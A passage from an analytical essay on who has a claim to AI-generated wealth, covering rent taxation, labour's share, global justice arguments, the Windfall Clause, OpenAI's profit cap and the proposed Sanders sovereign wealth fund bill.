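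Neither estimate measures how much of the companies' share is rent. An innovator who keeps 2% of the value but would have done the same work for 0.5% is collecting mostly rent, even though the public gets the other 98%. Defenders of the companies can use these figures to show that the public has already gained a great deal, but to show that taxing the companies' share would do harm, they need evidence about what people would have accepted for the same work.

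### What has happened to labour's share

Rents to owners worry people more if labour's share, the fraction of output that workers receive in pay and benefits, is also shrinking. In American businesses outside farming, this share was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947.

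AI can't be responsible for most of the fall in labor's share of income, which had dropped below 60% in the 2000s, long before ChatGPT. Some economists blame the growth of very large firms that employ few people relative to their sales, such as NVIDIA, an extreme case. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng found in 2020 that the long decline came entirely from a change in accounting. Statisticians had started to treat spending on software and research as investment, which adds to measured output and to owners' income but not to wages. The decline can still be real, but how to interpret it depends on who ought to get the income from ideas, which is much the same dispute as the one over AI.

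Ruan's survey of the research finds mixed results on AI itself. Some researchers find job growth where exposure to AI was high, as in Europe before generative AI, and others find job losses in parts of the United States. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied Danish workers and found that chatbots spread quickly but had little effect on earnings or recorded hours in their first years. So the case that AI will move income from workers to owners rests mostly on economic models.

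### Models in which owners gain

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Automation shifts some tasks to machines, which lowers labour's share of income, while new tasks that people do better raise it again. If the new tasks arrive quickly enough, wages keep up. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) ask what happens if machines can eventually do everything. If there are always harder tasks that machines haven't reached, wages can keep rising with automation. If the difficulty of human work has an upper limit, machines reach it and wages collapse. Nobody knows how hard the hardest useful task is, so their model can't determine which case applies.

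Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo look at wealth as well as wages. In their model, automation raises demand for capital, and savers supply more of it only if they earn a higher return. So people who already own assets gain both from having more capital at work and from earning a higher return on it. If savers would supply unlimited capital at the old return, the second gain would disappear.

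Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, goes further and assumes that richer households get control of more AI workers. On the day that transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human labour. The total amount of labour stays the same, and each household receives a part of it according to its wealth:

household's AI labour = (its wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ, scaled so that the parts add up to the total

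The number λ (lambda) sets how much wealth matters. Take two households, one with three times the other's wealth.

| λ | Richer household's part | Poorer household's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 1.2% |

At λ = 0, it is as if a government had given every household one AI worker to replace its own labour. Maresca's main case is λ = 1, though he suspects the true figure may be well above that. In his economy, 64% of income initially goes to labour and 36% to capital, so a worker with average pay and a tenth of average wealth starts with about 68% of average income. In the main case, this falls to 10%.

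Maresca assumes that productivity grows by 30% a year after the change. If the worker's income grew as fast, it would return to its old level in a little over seven years but would still be a tenth of the average. Whether that counts as a loss depends on the baseline, as it did for Nozick's proviso.

The model also predicts that people will compete to save before AI arrives, because their wealth at that point determines how much AI labour they get. Since everybody saves more, nobody gains an advantage, and everybody has less to spend in the meantime. Lenders could demand 10–16% on a one-year loan, compared with about 3% without the competition. One-year US government bonds paid about 4% when the paper came out. Savers may not have believed the early dates for AI that Maresca took from well-informed forecasters, or the effect may be weaker than the model implies.

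Maresca's argument depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is a formula in which the rich get more, though he doesn't specify how and allows that it could happen through markets or politics. The second is that the total amount of labour is fixed, so every household's gain is another's loss. Companies, however, can run more copies of an AI system whenever they have the chips, a case Maresca leaves for later work.

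Some evidence supports the first assumption. Zuckerman notes that in 2026, seven technology companies with large investments in AI made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from just over a fifth in 2022. Federal Reserve figures show that the richest tenth of American households own about two-thirds of the country's wealth but nearly nine-tenths of its shares. If AI income arrives mainly as gains on shares, it will be more unequal than wealth is, which corresponds to a λ above 1.

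### Taxing rent without scaring off investors

Suppose investors will put 100 into a project if they expect at least 110 back. One project is certain to return 150, and another is certain to return 115.

| | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 150 | 115 |
| Tax of half the gain above 100 | 125 | 107.5 |
| Tax of half the gain above 110 | 130 | 112.5 |

The ordinary profit tax in the middle row stops the second project, because investors would get less than the 110 they need. The tax in the last row falls only on rent, so both projects go ahead. In principle, the government could take 90% of the gain above 110 without stopping either project.

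A tax on high returns can discourage risky investment unless the government also shares the losses. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a one-in-ten chance of returning 1,500, for an average return of 150. A tax of half the return above 110 takes 695 from a successful project and leaves 805. The average return falls to 80.5, so nobody invests. If the government also pays 55, half of the 110, to each project that fails, the average return is 130 and the project goes ahead. The government is in effect a partner who puts up half the money and takes half the result. Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and refunds the tax value of losses, and companies still drill there.

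Unlike oil fields, AI companies can move at least some of their research and profits to another country. A tax on rent stops being harmless if companies can move the rent abroad. Governments also have to guess the return that investors need. If they guess 110 when investors need 120, they will stop some worthwhile projects.

A separate problem is that whether income looks like rent depends on when it is assessed. Once a company has spent $10 billion training a system, it will keep selling it as long as the price covers the running costs. Suppose it expects to earn $14 billion above those costs. A government could take $8 billion of that without reducing how much the company sells, so the $8 billion looks like rent. But the company would then recover only $6 billion of its $10 billion, and investors will be more wary of funding the next system. Economists call this kind of income quasi-rent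 because it is rent only after the investment has been made.

A government can promise that such a levy will happen only once, and sometimes people believe it. Britain took about £5 billion from its privatised utilities with a one-off tax in 1997, and those companies went on operating. The promise would be harder to believe in AI, where companies start on a new system as soon as they finish the last one. They also commit to spending years ahead. Tully reports that Anthropic can't cancel about 70%, by value, of $630 billion in contracts for computing power and equipment. A surprise tax wouldn't stop that spending, but it could leave the company unable to pay for it. Governments would do better to announce the rule before the companies invest, and keep to it.

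A pension fund that bought Anthropic shares at $83 paid a price that already included the profits everyone expected. If those profits are rent, the earlier shareholders collected it when they sold, and a new tax would fall on the pension fund, which may be unfair. This is a good argument for taxing early, before the shares change hands, and perhaps for taxing the gains of people who have already sold.

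If five companies each spend $10 billion to be six months ahead of the others, users gain a little from the competition, but society pays for much of the same work five times. A tax that persuaded one of them to stay out could leave people better off, even though it reduced investment.

### What would settle it

To judge whether AI profits are a reward or a rent, the return on everything investors put into AI in, say, 2024, including the failures, would be more useful than one company's high profits in one good year. If that return is 10–15% a year over a decade, the winners' fortunes were roughly what it took to get people to accept the risk. If it is 40%, those fortunes also included a large rent.

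Chip margins should show sooner whether AI profits are a lasting rent. NVIDIA keeps about 75% of its revenue after paying to make its products. If Amazon and others sell comparable chips freely and that share drops sharply, NVIDIA's high margin came from a shortage, and the rent was real but temporary. If the margin stays near 75% for years despite capable rivals, something else is protecting it, such as the difficulty of rewriting software for other chips, and the case for taxing it is stronger.

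Prices for work that a free open-weight model does equally well would help show whether developers' profits are a reward or a rent. A developer that can still charge several times its full costs for that work, including training, is profiting from customers' habits or contracts. If prices settle at about what it costs to train and run the systems, developers are earning a normal return and users are getting most of the gain. Anthropic says that cheaper long-term capacity will replace its short-term compute. If that happens and its margin doesn't recover, competition has probably passed the saving on to customers.

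The best evidence would come from a country that taxed AI profits above a normal return while its neighbours didn't. If spending on new systems there kept pace with spending in the neighbouring countries, the tax fell on rent. If it dropped, economists would still have to find out whether companies had cancelled projects or moved them across the border, and companies would have a strong incentive to say they had cancelled them.

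## Whether the claim belongs to a nation or to the whole world

A government that taxes AI companies still has to decide who gets the money. If the United States took 5% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $75 billion when the company went public, it could give each of 340 million Americans about $220, or everyone in the world about $9. One person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, according to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026). If the whole sum went to those people, each would get about $90, at least a month's income.

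The United States would raise this money under its own laws, but that doesn't show that only Americans have a claim to it. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses what a country can collect from AI companies to measure how much it can afford to pay out. Who should receive the money is a separate question, since the workers, data and minerals used to build AI come from many countries.

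### How far each argument reaches

People in many countries can claim a share of AI wealth because they contributed to today's systems. They include labellers in Kenya, chip makers in Taiwan and Indian programmers who answered questions on Stack Overflow. But nearly half the pages in Common Crawl are in English, so a rule that paid people for their text would send much of the money to countries that are already rich. Speakers of smaller languages would get little, and many of them are also served worse by the technology. AI systems perform far worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports.

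Paying through copyright would favour rich countries even more. A Bot Populi article argues that rights-holders from the Global North dominate the debate because they have the organisation and legal standing to take part. The article instead proposes a levy on sales of AI services, with the money going to libraries, open-access publishers, Wikipedia and publicly funded AI. Research and open-source models would be exempt.

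This would reach more people, but somebody would have to choose the institutions. The levy would also raise most of its money in countries with rich customers, so poor countries would gain only if the governments of those richer countries shared some of it with them.

Legitimate ownership does not depend on nationality. Norway's state fund owns shares in NVIDIA, so Norwegians have a small stake in the AI boom, while most Kenyan data labellers have none.

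A claim based on common inheritance covers the most people. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider the objection that fishers, small children and people on remote islands have contributed nothing to AI. They answer that nobody can work out who contributed what, so the best practical course is to ensure that everyone benefits. This is a good reason to pay everyone something, but it doesn't show that everyone should get the same amount, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that some people may be owed more than others.

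Nozick doubted that benefiting from other people's work creates a debt. He imagined neighbours who set up a public-address system and take turns entertaining everyone for a day with records and stories. He thought that someone who had enjoyed listening from her window wouldn't have to give up a day when her turn came. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies, unlike the listener, collected public knowledge on an industrial scale to make money from it.

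### Fellow citizens and foreigners

National borders matter most to theories of fair agreement. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls imagined a second agreement, between representatives of whole peoples who don't know how large or rich their own people is. They agree to keep treaties, respect human rights and help societies that lack the means to sustain decent institutions, but they do not adopt the difference principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains that the duty to help ends once every society has decent institutions, however large the gap between rich and poor countries.

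Rawls thought a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. In one of his examples, two countries start out equally rich. One industrialises while the other chooses a slower, rural life, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be unacceptable to tax the first country to compensate the second for its own choice.

This example fits AI badly, because countries like Kenya didn't choose a quieter life over a frontier AI industry. Few countries have investors who can pay for a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and American export controls limit who may buy the best chips. Rawls could fairly point to Taiwan, which was poor in 1950, has few natural resources and now makes most of the world's advanced chips. But few countries could follow it quickly enough to share in the present boom.

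Thomas Nagel gave a different reason for drawing the line at the border in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). Nagel argued that a state owes people a justification for the inequalities its laws produce because it forces them to obey those laws and claims to act in their name. American law determines who owns Anthropic. A cleaner in Ohio has to respect that ownership, and Congress makes the law in her name, so by this argument Congress owes her, but not a cleaner in Nairobi, a justification for letting a few people keep so much. Nagel agreed that people must help foreigners who are starving, but he called this a duty of humanity, not of justice.

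In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* ("Outside the state, no justice?"), a reply to Nagel, the philosopher Joshua Cohen and the social theorist Charles Sabel argue that most countries can't realistically leave the World Trade Organization, so its rules bind people much as a state's do. This argument is strong in the case of AI because those rules require members to protect copyright and trade secrets. If a Kenyan engineer obtained an American company's secret parameters, Kenya would be expected to protect the company.

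Other philosophers, including Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, used Rawls's own reasoning to argue against him. They thought the veil of ignorance should also hide people's nationality, since nobody earns it. Beitz argued that trade and investment already join countries in a single scheme of cooperation, so the difference principle should apply to the whole world. On his view, an AI fortune in California would be just only if no other arrangement did more for the world's poorest people.

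Brian Barry replied that trade isn't the right kind of cooperation. People have traded pottery and weapons since prehistoric times, and the spice trade didn't turn East and West into one society. Selling Claude subscriptions in Brazil is trade in Barry's sense, but training Claude on what Brazilians wrote is harder to describe as trade, because most of them never sold anything to Anthropic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a world that has become just, after which the island of Atlantis rises from the sea, full of people whose diamonds make them richer than everyone else. Anyone who thinks equality matters between all human beings, whatever their dealings with each other, has to say that the Atlanteans must share. Many people would disagree, because the Atlanteans have had nothing to do with the rest of us. AI companies are in a different position, because they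 learned from the rest of the world's writing and sell to it.

Beitz also argued that countries would agree to share the benefits of natural resources even if they didn't trade, since nobody earns the oil under their feet. Pogge proposed a global tax on the use of resources. Either scheme would miss most AI wealth, because natural resources account for less than 5% of income, as Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) report in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, citing other economists.

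Pogge's later argument, in *Real world justice* (2005), is about harm. He writes that citizens of rich countries see poverty as a reason to give aid and overlook how their governments' global rules help cause it. For example, a general who seizes power can sell the country's minerals, and buyers will treat the sale as valid. Some of those minerals may end up in AI chips. But changing the rules for buying minerals, the obvious remedy, wouldn't give the miners a share of NVIDIA. Critics also doubt that global rules cause as much poverty as Pogge believes.

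People can disagree about all this and still support sending some AI wealth abroad now. Many countries are far from having the institutions Rawls described, so the duty he proposed to help them still applies. He and Beitz would disagree about what rich countries owe once that duty has been met.

### When foreigners own the AI

A country behind the AI frontier may have access to very little AI wealth. Growiec and colleagues model an economy that needs both physical capital, including compute and robots, and instructions, which people or AI systems provide. As long as people must do some essential tasks, workers keep a steady share of income in the long run. Once AI can do everything, instructions become abundant, machines become the bottleneck, and nearly all income goes to the owners of the machines.

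In the model, foreigners can own part of a country's capital and AI and take the income home. In an example with invented numbers, the economy produces 100, of which 30 is wages, 60 is income from capital and 10 is income from AI services. Foreigners own 80% of the capital and all of the AI.

| | Wages | Home owners | Paid to all citizens | Goes abroad | Total at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign ownership | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
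| Foreign ownership | 30 | 12 | 0 | 58 | 42 |
| The same, with home-owned capital shared equally | 30 | 0 | 12 | 58 | 42 |
| The same, with a 25% tax on all capital income | 30 | 9 | 15 | 46 | 54 |

Foreign ownership can reduce inequality within a country, but only because it makes the country poorer. Growiec and colleagues add that it makes no difference to residents whether the income goes to foreigners or to AI systems that act on their own behalf.

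Their ranking of policies leaves out foreign ownership. They favour "universal basic capital", which gives every citizen a stake that nobody can sell, and a basic income funded by taxing capital. Taxes on land, energy and consumption do less. A tax on the use of AI has no lasting effect, because in their model the AI software's share of income shrinks towards zero.

The ranking changes for a country that owns little capital. In the example, sharing out home-owned capital leaves the national total at 42. The capital tax raises it to 54 because foreign owners pay it too, provided they don't move their machines elsewhere. If the data centre that serves the country is in Virginia, the country's taxes on capital, land and energy collect nothing from it. A consumption tax still raises money because the customers are at home, but they probably pay much of it themselves.

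Charging foreign companies for access to customers looks more promising. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal by Mark Garman, a retired Berkeley professor, to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in the country. A company can't move its customers the way it can move a data centre, but it can stop selling to a small country, so small countries would do better to bargain together.

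The model also assumes that the country owns nothing abroad. That rules out buying shares in foreign companies, as Norway does. The poorest countries have little money to buy them.

### What governments and companies have promised

In 2017 AI researchers meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on 23 principles, including that "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible". The psychologist Joshua Greene, interviewed in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018), takes the principle to mean that whoever gets powerful AI first should be told, "It's not yours." But the principle doesn't specify who should pay, how much or when. John Havens, who led work on AI ethics at the engineering association IEEE, wanted to add that people should benefit regardless of their wealth. Without this, a company could claim to follow the principle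 just by selling a lot of subscriptions.

International law offers a firmer basis for a worldwide claim. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science and protects the interests of authors. A 1966 covenant turned this right into a treaty obligation. China has ratified the covenant, but the United States has only signed it, so it doesn't bind the country where most AI profits arise.

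A right to benefit from a technology also differs from a right to its profits. After its engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, Volvo let other carmakers use the design for free. This saved a huge number of lives, but Volvo did not share its profits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who tell this story, would accept cheap access as a way to share benefits if prices didn't keep people out. They doubt that markets alone could provide such access to advanced AI. A third of humanity is still offline, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

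Current United Nations work on AI is mostly about access and safety, and none of it obliges companies to give up money. When the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities, which did not include sharing profits: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026)). By the middle of that month, more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a network to help each other build AI skills, and Guterres promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. The fund was still only a proposal in late November, and he leaves office at the end of December.

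At the November summit in Barbados, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept AI security principles before they can sell in a market. Governments could also use market access as leverage to ask for a share of the profits.

Rich countries may also have selfish reasons to share. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an international body that would buy or build AI systems for people the market neglects. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources could persuade countries behind the frontier to sign a safety treaty. Such a bargain would give rich countries a reason to keep their promises. But the best offers would probably go to countries that might otherwise build dangerous systems, which are unlikely to be the poorest.

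The Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to share exceptionally large profits, is meant to benefit people everywhere, while the 2026 Sanders bill would share AI wealth among Americans.

### People not yet born

If knowledge is a common inheritance, future generations are heirs too. Training an AI system doesn't use up the text it learns from, so they can still read it. But they could miss out on the wealth the system produces if people alive today spent all of it.

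Rawls thought each generation has to save only until it can pass on just institutions, and he put a similar limit on the duty to help poor countries. If AI makes people in 2100 many times richer than people are today, saving for them would take money from people who need it more. Defenders of the common inheritance can reply that heirs are entitled to their share even if they are rich. It is also far from certain that everyone's descendants will be rich.

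A permanent fund is a compromise that keeps the shares and spends only the return. If the $75 billion stake earned 4% a year above inflation, it could pay out $3 billion a year indefinitely. That is about $9 a year for each American, or less than $4 for each person living on less than $3 a day. Someone who is hungry now would be much better off with the $90 at once.

The case for a fund is stronger if AI wealth keeps growing, because the fund's payments would grow too. Growiec and colleagues want to ban people from selling their stakes in universal basic capital. Such a ban would also stop one generation from selling what the next should receive. The fund would need to hold more than AI shares, since today's leading AI companies may not be the ones making money in 2060.

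## Sharing that companies offer: the Windfall Clause, profit caps and donated shares

AI companies could share their wealth voluntarily, before anyone settles who has a claim to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a way to do this in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. Under his "common good principle", people should build such systems only to benefit everyone and to serve widely shared ideals. A company could accept this and still keep its profits up to some enormous ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year. Everything above that would be divided equally among all people. Bostrom thought the promise would cost a company almost nothing, because hardly any company would ever reach the ceiling.

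O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a proposal for a binding contract in *The Windfall Clause*. A company that signs promises to donate part of any profits it makes on a scale no company has reached before. It needs to sign early, while nobody knows which company will earn that much, because a company that already expects such profits has much more to lose by signing.

### What a company would owe

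O'Keefe and colleagues set the thresholds as shares of world output, so that they rise as the world economy grows. In their illustrative schedule, a company gives none of its pre-tax profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of those above 10%.

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would start paying when its profits passed $120 billion, and the rate would rise to 20% at $1.2 trillion. A company that made $2.4 trillion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $240 billion on the last $1.2 trillion, or about $251 billion in all.

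| Yearly profit | Share of world output | Payment | Payment as share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.08% | 0 | 0% |
| $310 billion | 0.26% | $1.9 billion | 0.6% |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | 10.5% |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.17 trillion | 18.1% |

The second row shows what NVIDIA would earn in a year at its autumn 2026 pace. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their paper, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Anthropic and OpenAI, which were making losses in autumn 2026, would owe nothing.

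Bostrom's version would take $1.4 trillion from the company that made $2.4 trillion, which is everything above its $1 trillion ceiling. A company that keeps nothing above the ceiling has no reason to earn more, and O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories always to gain from extra profit. They also wanted small payments to begin long before a windfall. These would give the company and the charities practice at handling the payments, and a company that had paid for years would find it hard to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

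O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would get the money, though they lean towards spending it worldwide. Divided equally among everyone in the world, $251 billion would come to about $30 a person. They cite evidence that deworming and malaria prevention do more good per dollar than giving people cash.

### Why directors might sign

Directors must act in their company's interests, so a shareholder might sue them for promising away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware law, since many large American companies are registered there. Delaware courts usually defer to directors' judgement and allow gifts of a reasonable size, using the limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide. A windfall payment could exceed that, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should consider what the promise was likely to cost when the company made it.

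*The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good* estimates what the clause would cost a hypothetical company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in a world with an output of $268 trillion. If it earned that much, the company would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, all those payments would cost about $65 billion in 2019. Because the company had only a 1% chance of owing them, the expected cost would be $650 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The paper compares the clause with the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options later brought him over $5 billion, but they were probably reasonable pay when the board granted them.

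This argument is good when a windfall is unlikely, but it weakens as the odds improve. If a company today had a 10% chance of making $2.4 trillion a year from 2036, the same method would put the cost of signing at about $87 billion, which the directors of a leading AI company could not present as a small expense.

Companies would also need a reason to sign the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signing would win goodwill from customers and help with hiring. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. Signing might also make governments less likely to seize a company or tax it heavily. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, tried something similar after making a fortune from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare,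 worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

If the Windfall Clause protects companies from tax, the public could lose more tax revenue than it gains in donations. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a contract can't stop a government from taxing, and they would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. But they also list protection from "excessive" taxation among the reasons for companies to sign, and companies and voters will disagree about what is excessive.

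### Whether rivals would sign too

Investors may prefer a company that has not signed a Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest offering new investors shares that are paid before any donations under the clause. But a company that kept issuing such shares would eventually have little left to donate.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, propose a clause that takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so that signing first does not put a company at a disadvantage. They then use Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman's model of an AI race to examine whether companies would want to sign.

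In the model, each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 and losing to a rival is worth 1 − e, so a high e means that companies hate to lose. If the companies know each other's strengths and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses:

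safety = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Now suppose that the companies have all promised to donate a fraction τ of the prize, and that each values a donated dollar at 80 cents. Losing matters less, because the winner keeps less. In the formula, e shrinks to:

e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − 0.2τ)

If companies promise to give away about 65% of the prize, the leader chooses full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87 despite the donation. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous, and that they would rarely want to leave after learning who is ahead.

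This is encouraging, but the example depends on a promise of 65%. O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule takes about 10% of a $2.4 trillion profit, and a promise of 10% would raise the leader's safety only from 0.40 to 0.44. In this example, the leader also gains from the clause only if it values a donated dollar at 29 cents or more. A founder who cares about malaria might well value it that highly, but a pension fund that owns shares probably wouldn't. And if the clause needs every competitor's signature, a single developer in any country can block it.

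*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also recommends a windfall clause. In its model, companies stop rushing to release AI if the winner and the loser split the prize equally. But under O'Keefe and colleagues' clause, the money would go to good causes rather than to the losing company, so companies might still rush.

### A gift or a debt

A founder who thinks she deserves her fortune can sign a windfall clause without changing her mind, and so can a follower of Nozick, who believes owners may give away what is theirs. The clause is compatible with both views because it treats the money as the company's until the company gives it away.

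Other claimants will object that giving away profits doesn't settle what a company already owes. A baker who makes a fortune from stolen grain and gives a tenth of the money to a hospital still owes the farmer. A novelist whose book a company copied without a licence could make the same complaint as the farmer. On the common-inheritance view, companies owe a fee for using what belongs to everyone, and that fee is due long before their profits reach 1% of world output.

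The clause fits better with the idea of fair agreement. Companies that sign before they know who will win are a little like the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, except that they know they are AI companies. A translator who expects to lose her work to AI has no part in the agreement, and she would be unlikely to choose a rule that pays almost nothing until one company makes over a trillion dollars a year. *Predistribution over Redistribution* looks for a better option than the clause and draws on Rawls's hope that all citizens would have the means to take an active part in the economy. A donation made after the windfall would come too late to give them those means.

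Furendal thinks the clause is "bound to remain an empty promise" because people trust the industry less now that companies like OpenAI have retreated from their early ideals. This is too strong as a point of law, since O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would enforce a signed clause. But no leading AI company appears to have signed one in almost seven years. A company that made 2% of world output might also be able to outspend or corrupt whoever tried to enforce the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues admit this, and suggest giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in court.

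### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI is the best test so far of such a promise, because it once made one. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a company to raise money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

In 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board. It also received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the cap had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong companies. Investors were also pressing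 for the change. The Japanese group SoftBank could have cut its investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

Whether the public lost by this depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the caps would have let investors and staff collect $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received anything.

| Total paid to all owners over time | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
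|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation is better off with shares than with the profit cap if OpenAI is very successful but doesn't make a windfall. If OpenAI does make a windfall, the Foundation is much worse off with shares, although its right to extra shares would narrow the gap. OpenAI gave up the cap before anyone knew whether there would be a windfall, which is when the cap would have mattered most.

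Ordinary people could not sue to keep OpenAI's profit cap, although its nonprofit was supposed to benefit all of humanity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, negotiated conditions and let the change go ahead. A windfall clause would improve on this by giving a named recipient a contract to enforce, but the recipient could agree to weaker terms, as OpenAI's nonprofit did.

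### A stake for the American public

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper that proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth that AI brings. The paper left governments and AI companies to work out how to pay for the fund.

In June, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026) described discussions about a government stake in OpenAI, with the details still unsettled. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes an offer to donate 1–5% of the company's shares to start the fund, at no cost to taxpayers. OpenAI had reportedly been discussing the idea with White House officials for more than a year. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) says Altman also suggested that the other leading AI companies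 give 5% each. OpenAI would then not bear the cost alone, but the other companies would have to agree or Congress would have to compel them.

The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that the talks were at an early stage on 2 July. In August, Zuckerman was still asking whether Trump should set up an AI fund, and no deal appears to have followed.

*OpenAI in talks to hand Trump's White House a $43bn stake* (Young, 2026) values 5% of the company at $43 billion. That is about $126 for each American, or roughly $5 a year if the fund paid out only a 4% return. Unlike a windfall clause, the stake has no profit threshold. If OpenAI made $310 billion a year, 5% of the profit would be $15.5 billion before tax, against $1.9 billion under the clause. At $2.4 trillion, the stake would earn $120 billion and the clause would collect $251 billion. The stake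 is therefore worth more to the public unless OpenAI's profits become enormous, though only Americans would benefit from it.

Altman has argued that a financial stake is the best way to share the gains from AI with the public. Young sees OpenAI as courting the Trump administration before a share sale that could value the company at $1 trillion. Both could be right, and a selfish motive wouldn't make the shares less valuable, but it is a reason to ask what the company expects in return. Abdullahi (2026) raises the problem of regulatory conflicts in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a safety agency delayed a new system and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the government's fund would lose $4.3 billion.

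If OpenAI gave the government new shares, every existing owner would hold a slightly smaller part of the company. If the Foundation still held 26%, it would bear about $11 billion of the gift's $43 billion cost, and the other shareholders would bear the remaining $32 billion. The Foundation's $11 billion, which was meant for all of humanity, would go to Americans.

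## Sharing required by law: public shares, taxes and dividends

OpenAI has offered the American public up to 5% of its shares. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would take 50% of the shares of every large AI company, whether or not its owners agree. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Unless it passes, it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

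### How the Sanders bill works

The bill would impose an excise tax, meaning a tax on a particular activity, which companies would pay in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. The business would be worth no more than before, so each old share would lose about half its value. For someone who bought 100 Anthropic shares at $83, the value of those shares would fall from $8,300 to about $4,150.

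The Treasury would receive the same mix of share classes that existing owners hold, so founders couldn't keep control by giving it non-voting shares. Anthropic's founders, whose single special share carries 50.1% of the general votes, would apparently have to let the government own an identical one.

A company would qualify once it took in more than $200 million a year from AI. AI here includes AI data centres, chips and other equipment for AI, robots that use AI, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split them off. Google would have to separate its AI work from search advertising, and Amazon its AI data centres from its shops. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, took about two years to break up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

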